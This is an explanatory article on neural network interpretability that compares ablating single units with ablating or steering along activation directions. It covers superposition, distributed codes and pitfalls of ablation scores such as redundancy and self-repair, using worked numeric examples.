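# Perturbing Single Neurons and Perturbing Directions in Neural Network Activations

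## Units, activation vectors and the gradient

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the last list is the output, such as a probability for each digit or each possible next word. Researchers can record all the intermediate numbers for any input. To find out which internal parts of a network matter for what it does, they also run perturbation experiments, in which they change some of these numbers while the network runs and measure how much the output changes. The simplest version switches off one number at a time. Another shifts a layer's whole list of numbers along a chosen direction.

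### Why recording activity is not enough

One number in a layer might rise whenever the image contains a dog. To search for such correlations systematically, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a layer's numbers. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a successful probe doesn't show whether the network itself uses the property in making its predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can even succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the output, and recommends probing only as a source of hypotheses.

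A counting experiment shows how wide the gap can be. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer until it counted black shapes on a grid without error. This type of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch, plus one summary list for the whole image. Huang and Chang then fitted probes at each depth, and also copied the numbers for individual patches from one image's run into another's.

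In the final layers, probes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy from a patch containing an object, yet replacing that patch's numbers with those from an image with a different count no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but a transplant from a two-object image made the network answer "two" for an image with one object. The pattern held across 20 image pairs, though only in one modest network on an artificial task. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the last layers the summary list has stopped collecting information from the patches, so the count remains in them unused.

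### Lesions, in brains and in networks

The method of breaking something to see what fails comes from neuroscience. In a lesion study, experimenters damage a region of the brain, and if a behaviour then suffers, they infer that the region helps to produce it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents ablation in neural networks as the same kind of intervention. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives animal examples. In one, removing the cochlea in newborn cats helped to show that the comparison of loudness between the two ears appears before the auditory pathways finish maturing.

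Meyes and colleagues applied the procedure to a small network that reads handwritten digits. They removed a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero, then tested the network again. Removing one unit lowered accuracy from the original 94.6% by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4.

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, noted that technical limits made it difficult to silence a single neuron in a living brain, whereas in an artificial network an experimenter can silence any neuron exactly and record how every other neuron responds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that researchers were already damaging artificial networks in the 1980s, mostly to demonstrate graceful degradation, the tendency of performance to decline gradually as damage accumulates.

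*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "ablation" in machine learning. Engineers often remove a component from a design to show that it is useful. In lesion-style experiments, the meaning used here, researchers disable parts of a trained network to learn what those parts do.

### Units, vectors and directions

A *unit* is one coordinate of a layer's activity. It can be a single neuron or, in a convolutional network (the standard design for images before transformers), a whole feature map, which is the set of one filter's responses across the image. The *activation vector* h lists the values of all units in one layer for one input. For example, a layer with two units might have h = (2, 1).

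The list h can also be seen as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A *direction* v is a vector of length one in that space. The axis of unit i is the direction e_i, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The vector (0.6, 0.8) is also a direction, and it involves both units. The *projection* of h onto v measures how far h extends along v. It equals the dot product v·h, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Projecting h onto e_i gives the value of unit i.

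So nothing in the geometry favours the unit axes, and whether a network favours them is an empirical question. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with the images whose activation vectors had the largest projections onto random directions. In a digit classifier and in AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, both kinds of collection looked equally coherent. The images in one set, for instance, shared a rounded stroke. This result weakens the case for treating units as the natural place to look for meaning. However, the test relied on visual inspection of the most extreme images, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that it does not explain how the network behaves on the rest.

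In language models, this depends on the part of the network. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the *residual stream* for each word or word fragment in the text. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the word's initial encoding and all earlier updates. Two kinds of component compute these updates. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately.

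Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain why the MLP and the residual stream differ. Inside the MLP, a non-linear function acts on each unit separately (the common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero), which gives the unit axes a special status, called a "privileged basis". No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so in theory a variable could lie along any line there. In practice, individual coordinates of the stream do stand out. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

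### Three interventions

*Single-unit ablation* fixes one unit at a constant c and leaves the others alone:

h′ = h − (h_i − c) e_i

The constant is often zero, but researchers also use the unit's average over a dataset or its value on a different input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions that a component may never be zero in normal operation, in which case part of the measured damage comes from the replacement value being unusual.

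*Directional ablation* removes from h its component along v:

h′ = h − (v·h) v

Afterwards the projection onto v is zero, and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged. If v is the axis e_i, the formula sets unit i to zero, so zeroing a unit is a special case. The sign of v makes no difference, since v and −v lie on the same line. In a transformer, experimenters often repeat the operation at every layer because a later layer could otherwise write the missing component back into the residual stream. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses a projection method that does this.

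*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how far to push the activations along v, and its sign sets which way. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction while it wrote the rest. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. Steering tests whether adding more of what lies along v is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the network depends on what is already there for the inputs at hand. A direction can pass one test and fail the other.

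### The gradient

The three formulas take v as given. One way to get a direction is to compute the *gradient* g of a single number, such as the network's score for the answer "dog". The gradient has one entry per unit, which measures the score's sensitivity to that unit as the rate at which the score changes when the unit changes and the others stay fixed. The backward pass that computes error signals during training can compute all the entries at once. Barrett and colleagues count access to gradients among the advantages that researchers who study artificial networks have over neuroscientists.

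If the score for the earlier two-unit layer, with h = (2, 1), is 3 times the first unit plus 4 times the second, then the score is 10 and its gradient is g = (3, 4). Raising the first unit by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, and raising the second by the same amount adds 0.4. The rate of change along any direction v is the dot product g·v, called the *directional derivative*. Along (0.6, 0.8) it is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is more than along either axis because (0.6, 0.8) is the direction of the gradient, in which the score rises fastest. Along (0.8, −0.6) it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so moving in this direction leaves the score unchanged even though the score depends on both units and both change.

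Real networks are nonlinear, so their gradients change from input to input. If the score were the product of the two units, the gradient at (2, 1) would be (1, 2), and the second unit would look twice as important as the first. At (1, 3) the gradient would be (3, 1), and the first unit would look three times as important as the second. A gradient describes how small changes to one activation vector affect the score, but it may not predict the effect of large changes.

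Sensitivity can also vary greatly between directions, so the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to its effect unless its direction is also known. Szegedy and colleagues showed this for the input of a digit classifier, where the vector is the image itself. For each training image, they used optimisation to find a small change to the pixels that made the network misclassify it. Changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, caused an error on every image. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on 5% of images.

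### Why the intervention should follow the information

The same two-unit layer shows why the choice between units and directions matters. Suppose the variable of interest is the projection onto v = (0.6, 0.8) and the score is the weighted sum from before.

| Intervention | New h | Projection onto v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 10 |
| Zero the first unit | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 4 |
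| Zero the second unit | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 6 |
| Remove the component along v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Steer along v with α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 | 25 |

Ablating either unit alone removes only part of the variable, so the score falls only part of the way. With two units, the effect is still large enough to detect easily. But suppose a variable is spread evenly over all 768 units of a layer, the width of Huang and Chang's network, and the activation vector lies along the variable's direction. Zeroing one unit then shrinks the projection by one part in 768, or about 0.13%. An experimenter who tests the units one by one could find that none of them matters, even though the variable they jointly carry determines the output. The units may also be *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things, as expected under *superposition*, the storage of more variables than there are units. Zeroing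 one of them then disturbs other variables as well. Intervening along the variable's direction changes the whole variable at once and disturbs other variables less.

Sentiment in language models seems to fit this pattern. The sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found in the residual stream were not sparse, meaning that they did not reduce to a handful of units. Ablating the direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) used a *matched random control* in three language models to check whether such damage depends on which direction is removed. Removing a sentiment axis made the models worse at reading sentiment, while removing random directions of the same size reduced accuracy by at most 0.88 percentage points.

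The argument assumes that the variable lies along a straight line and that someone has found the right one. Barez and colleagues regard the first assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The second can fail even when a direction looks convincing. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction in Gemma, Google's family of open language models, that tracked whether an earlier gain or loss in a gambling scenario had already been settled. The direction also tracked this on prompts that were not used to construct it, but pushing the activations along it did not reliably change the risks the model took.

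## How networks spread one variable over many units

Testing units one by one would miss a variable spread evenly over all 768 units of a layer, but that example was hypothetical. In trained networks, how badly single-unit tests fail depends on how the networks store their variables.

### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two basic ways a network can represent entities. In a *local* code, each entity has its own unit. In a *distributed* code, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

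Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, points out that NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, uses local representations for its input and distributed ones for its output. The input has a pool of units for each letter position, with one unit per letter, so an "e" switches on a single unit in its pool. The output units stand for phonetic features. The vowel in "we" has the value 1 for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency", and 0 for "back", "stop" and "nasal". Removing the "e" unit from an input pool would remove the network's input signal for an "e" in that position. Removing the "nasal" unit would affect every nasal sound without completely eliminating any of them.

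Whether a network's code counts as distributed depends on which variables the researcher has in mind. The "nasal" unit, for example, is part of a distributed code for sounds, but it is also a local code for nasality. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto therefore define "distributed" as a many-to-many relationship between two kinds of representation, such as concepts and neurons. They compare the word to "moving", which also makes sense only relative to something else.

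One practical advantage of distributed codes is that they generalise. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network makes small changes to many connection weights to learn that chimpanzees like onions. The pattern for gorillas overlaps with the pattern for chimpanzees, so the same changes make the network more likely to treat gorillas as liking onions. Overlap between the patterns for unrelated facts causes errors, called interference. Perpendicular patterns would prevent both interference and automatic generalisation.

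Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for completely different kinds of content, with distributed codes inside each module. They described this scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". On this view, damaging a whole module could have a very specific effect even if damaging any one of its units did not.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed, as a hypothesis about human intuition, that concepts are complex patterns over many units and that each unit participates in many such patterns. Modellers of that period often chose the input and output patterns themselves, borrowing features from linguistics and other fields, so their models showed that distributed codes could work but not that training produces them.

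### Rotated codes and redundant copies

A variable can fail to line up with a unit for several reasons, and ablation has different effects in each case. The mildest is a *rotated code*, in which the layer has at least as many units as variables, but the variables lie along perpendicular directions that are not the unit axes. Suppose a two-unit layer stores an object's size along (0.6, 0.8) and its brightness along (0.8, −0.6). For an object of size 2 and brightness 1, the activation vector is

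h = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1)

Projecting h onto the two directions recovers both values exactly, giving 2 and 1. But zeroing the first unit changes the size from 2 to 0.8 and the brightness from 1 to −0.6, so it changes both variables without removing either. Directional ablation along (0.6, 0.8) sets the size to 0 and leaves the brightness at 1.

Redundant copies cause a different problem. If two units each hold the same variable and nothing else, each looks like a clean detector. Suppose the variable is 3. Zeroing one unit halves the result to 1.5 if the next layer averages the two, but if the next layer takes the larger value, the result stays at 3 and the unit appears irrelevant. Zeroing both units, or removing the direction that weights them equally, eliminates the variable in either case.

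### Superposition

With more variables than units, no arrangement of perpendicular directions can hold them all. Superposition stores them along overlapping directions instead. The smallest instructive case has three variables, A, B and C, in two units, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

A: (1, 0)  B: (−0.5, 0.87)  C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. To read a variable back, the next layer projects h onto that variable's direction, which gives the variable's value minus half the sum of the other two. The layer then applies a ReLU to set negative results to zero.

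| Active variables, each at 1 | h | Projections onto A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the interference with B and C is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the read-out is perfect. When A and B are both active, each is read out at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out completely. The scheme therefore works as long as the variables are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually zero. If each is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.8% of inputs. A layer that kept A and B on perpendicular axes and ignored C would lose C on the 10% of inputs where it is active.

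Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find such arrangements without help. Their networks received a list x of n artificial variables, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compressed the list into m units, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expanded it again:

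h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusted W and the constants b to make x′ match x, penalizing errors more heavily on variables that the experimenters had marked as more important. Each column of W is the direction for one variable, so the experimenters could see how the network had arranged the directions by looking at W.

With 20 variables and 5 units, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important variables and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every variable was always active. As the variables became sparser (more often zero), it stored more than five of them, and the less important ones were the first to share directions. A smaller network with five variables and two units stored four of the variables as two pairs of opposite directions when the variables were zero 80% of the time. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a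 pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues explain these results as a balance between two terms in the training error. Storing another variable lowers the error on that variable, but every overlap between its direction and another adds interference. Without the ReLU, the interference always adds at least as much error as storing the extra variable removes. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one variable is active, as in the first row of the table. Sparsity makes this the most common case apart from an input of all zeros. A negative constant in b can also push small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

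A space with m dimensions holds only m exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with m, so larger layers have room for many more. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from the toy model to real networks, and they suspect that its neat geometry is partly a peculiarity of their set-up.

Superposition also limits what a directional intervention can achieve. In the three-variable layer, removing the component along B while only A is active lowers A's read-out from 1 to 0.75. If an experimenter instead adds B's direction at strength 1 while A is active, A loses half its strength, as the second row of the table shows. In a rotated code, an intervention along one variable's direction leaves the others unchanged. The loss from ablation is the square of the dot product between the two directions, so it shrinks quickly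 as they approach a right angle and is 1% at a dot product of 0.1.

### Why polysemantic units do not prove superposition

Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable, because a layer with more variables than units has too few units for each variable to have its own. In the three-variable layer, for instance, all three variables affect the first unit. Other codes also produce polysemantic units, so finding them doesn't establish that a layer uses superposition.

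In the rotated code, the first unit equals 0.6 times the size plus 0.8 times the brightness, so it responds to both, even though the layer has two units and could give each variable its own. Mixed units can also be useful for computation. For example, a network could multiply two numbers x and y using some units that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y, because the product equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

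A unit may sometimes seem polysemantic because the observer lacks a concept for the single variable it carries. For example, a unit that tracked how slippery a surface is would respond to ice, wet tiles and polished floors, which might seem unrelated to someone with no concept of slipperiness.

In superposition, a network stores more variables than it has units, so no rotation of the axes can give every variable its own axis. Such a rotation exists when there are no more variables than units and their directions are perpendicular. Applying this test to a real network requires a list of the variables it stores, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out. The test works on the toy model only because its designers specified the variables.

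### Are the unit axes special?

Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in image classifiers looked as meaningful as single units. They suggested that the semantic information lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that the unit axes are no better than a random set of axes for inspecting it. Their evidence was collections of images with short descriptions, such as "sensitive to upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for one unit. That description names two different things, as do some of the descriptions for random directions. They reported no numerical score for coherence and no ratings by independent judges.

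One reason to expect coherent collections from almost any direction is that similar images tend to produce similar activation vectors. If one handwritten 5 has an extreme projection onto some direction, other 5s of the same shape will probably rank high too.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled images in which people had marked concepts such as lamps, cat legs, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit in a convolutional network, they found the image regions where its response was in the top 0.5% of its responses over the whole dataset. They then compared these regions with the regions marked for each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different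 concepts that had a detector.

Bau and colleagues tested whether the unit axes were special by randomly rotating the activation vectors of a 256-unit layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, so that each coordinate became a mixture of the original units. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%. If concepts lay along most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, the rotated coordinates should have matched about as many concepts as the original units, though different ones. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and the drop grew with the amount of rotation.

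A rotation is reversible, so lost information can't explain the drop. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly and produce the same outputs. The extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on two more AlexNets, one trained on a different collection of place photographs and the other on photographs of objects. The number of matched concepts fell substantially in both.

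This is better evidence than the image collections, because it uses a fixed criterion and checks each unit's strong responses across the whole dataset. It shows that training had aligned the units of these networks with recognisable concepts more closely than chance would. It doesn't show that each concept was represented by only one unit, because the threshold of 0.04 allows a loose match, and a unit can detect lamps while many others also carry information about them. Bau and colleagues note earlier findings that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units. Their score also leaves out any variable that isn't on the list of labelled concepts, and it doesn't measure whether a unit affects the output, which researchers have tested separately by ablating units before and after a rotation.

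### Why a ReLU favours the unit axes

Bau and colleagues rotated the activations only to measure them. If the network itself had stored its variables in the rotated form before a ReLU, its computation would have changed. In the layer that stores size along (0.6, 0.8) and brightness along (0.8, −0.6), an object of size 2 and brightness 1 gives h = (2, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because neither entry is negative. An object of size 0 and brightness 1 gives h = (0.8, −0.6), which the ReLU turns into (0.8, 0). Projecting the result onto the two directions shows that the size has risen from 0 to 0.48 and the brightness has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

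If size and brightness each had their own unit, the ReLU would treat them independently, and the same object would pass through unchanged as (0, 1). Any function that acts on each unit separately treats the unit axes differently from other directions, unless it only rescales all the units by the same factor. This asymmetry can lead training to place variables on the axes. Elhage and colleagues stress that such a privileged basis encourages alignment with the axes but doesn't guarantee it, and that superposition discourages it. A network that needs more variables than it has units must give up some alignment to store them.

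Where no such function is applied, the axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors a language model first uses to encode words. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read the embeddings by the inverse of M, leaves the model's output unchanged for every input but changes what each coordinate means. The same argument applies, at least approximately, to the residual stream, because a transformer's components read from it and write to it through weight matrices that could be adjusted to cancel such a change. A few coordinates of the stream do stand out in practice, but they need not correspond to meaningful variables.

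### Distributed codes in language models

We would therefore expect a distributed code in the residual stream, and the sentiment directions described earlier are consistent with this, since they did not reduce to a handful of coordinates. MLP units are a harder case because their axes are privileged. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2022 that units with one clean meaning seemed to be rare in large language models, whereas the early layers of some image classifiers contain many, such as curve detectors. This observation is consistent with superposition, since most words and topics are absent from most passages of text, so the corresponding variables are sparse. It doesn't rule out other sources of polysemantic units. Not every behaviour involves the whole layer, since experimenters have traced some language-model behaviours to small sets of MLP units.

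More recent work examines the connections between variables rather than how the variables are stored. In the three-variable layer, the read-out for B contains −0.5 times A only because their directions overlap; the variables themselves are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections in toy models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and have come to regard them as a central obstacle to describing how a language model works in general, as opposed to why it produced one particular output. Someone analyzing a single input can ignore a spurious connection from A to B if A is inactive, but someone describing the model's behavior on all inputs has to include the connection or show that it serves no useful function.

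## What removing one unit measures

To score a unit by ablation, an experimenter chooses four things: the unit i, the replacement value c, a measure F of the network's output, and a set of inputs. The network then processes each input twice, once normally and once with h_i held at c. The score is the average drop in the output:

s_i = average of [F(h) − F(h′)], where h′ is the activation vector after the ablation

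Suppose F is a linear read-out, meaning a weighted sum g_1h_1 + g_2h_2 + … of the units. Every term except unit i's cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

s_i = average of g_i (h_i − c)

Ablation sets a unit to a constant c. The unit's score is its read-out weight times the resulting change in its value, so even a unit with a large weight scores zero on any input where its value was already c. If c is the unit's mean over the inputs, its average score is zero whatever its weight. Experimenters who use the mean therefore need a measure that can't cancel across inputs, such as the squared change in the output.

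The measured effect also depends on which inputs are tested. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues removed half the units in the first layer of a small network that classifies handwritten Japanese characters. Accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points on one character class and by 0.4 on another. A single average over all ten classes would hide this difference.

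Even with sensible choices, the score can mislead in several ways, which small examples make easy to see.

### Dilution

Take a layer of 100 units, each with the value 1 and a read-out weight of 0.1, so that the output is 10. Zeroing one unit lowers the output to 9.9, a loss of 1%. Now take the direction v that has 0.1 in every entry. Its length is one, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the projection of h onto it is 10. Removing that component sets all 100 units to zero, and the output with them. (The gradient of the output also has 0.1 in every entry, so it points along v.)

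The single-unit scores are correct, and the 100 losses of 0.1 add up to the full 10. But an experimenter can't tell from 100 small, equal scores whether the units carry one variable or 100. A pass-or-fail measure can miss the losses entirely. If the network answers "yes" whenever the output is at least 5, removing any one unit leaves the answer unchanged, and the experimenter would have to remove 51 units to change it.

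Trained networks often tolerate large removals. Meyes and colleagues first removed 10% of a layer at a time, saw only marginal changes in accuracy, and then reported removals of 50%. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) held a random half of the attention units in the language model Mistral 7B at constant values. With the best of their replacement values, the model still predicted 51% of next tokens (words or word fragments) correctly, compared with 60% before. Dilution would produce these results, but so would units that duplicate one another.

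Some variables are concentrated in very few units. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, prompted four language models to classify short factual statements as true or false. In Llama 3 8B, setting just one MLP unit to the value it takes on the opposite statement cut the model's preference for the correct verdict by 53%. In the other three models, a similar effect required changing two units.

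### Misplacement

A score can also point to the wrong unit. In the rotated code described earlier, let A be the variable along (0.6, 0.8) and B the variable along (0.8, −0.6). When both equal 1, the activation vector is (1.4, 0.2).

| Intervention | New h | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| Zero unit 1 | (0, 0.2) | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Zero unit 2 | (1.4, 0) | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Remove the component along A | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |

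Removing unit 1 lowers A by 0.84, while removing unit 2 lowers it by only 0.16. An experimenter would conclude that A depends mainly on unit 1, although A's direction has its larger entry on unit 2.

The ranking is wrong because B contributes to both units. Unit 1's value of 1.4 is 0.6 from A plus 0.8 from B, and unit 2's value of 0.2 is 0.8 from A minus 0.6 from B. Zeroing a unit removes both contributions, so B increases the effect of removing unit 1 and reduces the effect of removing unit 2.

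If B were absent, h would be (0.6, 0.8), and zeroing units 1 and 2 separately would reduce A by 0.36 and 0.64, which is the right order. If B were −1, h would be (−0.2, 1.4), so zeroing unit 1 would increase A by 0.12 and zeroing unit 2 would reduce it by 1.12. Averaging over inputs where B is equally often 1 and −1 gives reductions of 0.36 and 0.64 again. But averaging only helps if B varies independently of A. If A stands for dogs and B for leashes, and nearly all the photographs of dogs include a leash, more photographs of the same kind won't correct the ranking.

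### Redundancy

In the third example the output is min(1, h_1 + h_2 + h_3), and all three units have the value 1. The sum is 3, so the output is 1. Removing any one unit leaves a sum of 2, and removing any two leaves a sum of 1. The output stays at 1, so every unit and every pair scores zero, but removing all three units lowers the output to 0. The gradient is also zero, because a small change to a sum of 3 doesn't affect the output.

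*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this blind spot is general. The proof uses a network in which one component backs up another part and a second component does nothing. In the intact network, the two components have the same activation and gradient, and removing either one has no effect, so no score based on those measurements can tell them apart. The difference appears only when the part being backed up is removed.

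In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018), Chen, Ding and colleagues looked for redundancy within the layers of image classifiers to explain a finding by Morcos and colleagues that units responding mainly to one class of object were no more important than others. For each unit, Chen and colleagues generated an image that excited it as much as possible relative to the rest of its layer, then counted how many other units responded to that image more strongly. In the early layers of a small network, class-selective units had more of these potential substitutes than unselective ones, which would explain why removing the selective units did little harm.

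The pattern did not appear in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. A second unit's strong response to one synthetic image is also only indirect evidence that it can substitute for the first, since the next layer may use the two units differently.

### Compensation by later layers

In these examples the read-out never changes, but in a deep network, removing a component also changes the inputs and outputs of every later layer. Most of the evidence concerns components larger than a single unit, such as whole attention layers or the parallel parts within them, called *heads*. Experimenters usually measure the output as a *logit*, the model's raw score for one possible next token.

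A component's *direct effect* is the amount it adds to the logit through the residual stream while everything else stays at its normal value. Ablation measures the *total effect*, which also includes how later layers respond to the removal. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) call the difference between the two self-repair. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later layers have made up for the other 0.3.

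In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of removing a layer's output in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer's output should also disrupt the later layers that use it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

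Part of the explanation was that a later attention layer often contributed more after the removal, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer also lowered it less. When they removed attention layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the removed layer's direct effect. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 1 would have an ablation score of only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues warn against taking a small ablation effect to mean that a component is unimportant.

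The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training. One earlier proposal was that dropout causes this kind of robustness, but the result shows that dropout isn't necessary for it.

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair when they removed single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

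Some of this self-repair comes from normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so this step multiplies everything that remains by a larger factor. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. If the factor rises by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, and the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

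They also traced some self-repair to MLP units that counteract a head in normal operation. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by 0.3. Here the ablation score is a fair measure of the head's net contribution, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it. A head with a true backup could also score 0.3, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. With a true backup, the intact network relies on the head for the full 1, and the backup only makes a difference after the head is removed.

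Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition was there all along. In their true-or-false task, they moved the most important units gradually from their normal values towards the values they take on the opposite statement. They describe each position by a dose λ, which is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. At each dose, they measured how much each of 81 later directions (MLP units and directions derived from the model's weights) contributed to the correct verdict. A straight line described most of the results:

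contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the later direction's contribution at the halfway point, and γ measures how strongly that contribution depends on the units being moved. A backup that became active only when the signal disappeared would bend the line. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of those 68, so these directions contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

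These experiments cover one task and one answer position, and the straight line holds only between the two natural values. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because exchanging a unit's value for another natural one may not shorten the residual stream vector.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar pattern in whole layers. In five of seven families of open language models, layers in the first two-thirds of the network partly reversed the output of the layer just before them while the models processed ordinary text. When the researchers subtracted a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer's output tended to point in the same direction as the missing one, most clearly in early layers. They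 caution that the removal creates states that never occur in normal use, and that this compensation may have a different cause from the reversals on ordinary text.

### Choosing the replacement value

An ablation replaces a unit's value with another, and the new value can do damage of its own. Suppose a unit is at 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and later layers treat higher values as evidence of truth. Setting the unit to 0 makes it stronger evidence of falsehood than it ever normally is, whether the statement is true or false. Setting it to 2 removes the difference between the two kinds of statement without favouring either. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zeroing the unit on a true statement is a dose of −2, which puts it twice as far from the neutral value of 2 as its normal value on a false statement.

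In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson separate two sources of damage from replacing a component's value. *Deletion* is the loss of the component's information about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by misleading information in the replacement, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or may conflict with information from other components. They consider deletion the proper measure of importance and look for the replacement that adds the least spoofing.

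The three common replacements are zero, the component's mean and its value on a randomly drawn input (*resample ablation*). *Counterfactual ablation* uses the component's value on a matched input that lacks the relevant information, for example the same sentence with different names. This keeps the replacement compatible with the rest of the sentence, but researchers have to design matched inputs for every task. *Optimal ablation* uses the constant that minimises the difference between the ablated and intact models' predictions, averaged over the chosen inputs.

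Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling cannot produce less damage than optimal ablation. Let D(a) be the average damage when the constant a replaces the component on every input. Optimal ablation gives the minimum of D. Zero ablation gives D(0), and mean ablation gives D at the mean. Resampling gives an average of D over the values it draws, because each draw is independent of the current input. None of these results can be lower than the minimum. All these methods delete the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage above the minimum to spoofing.

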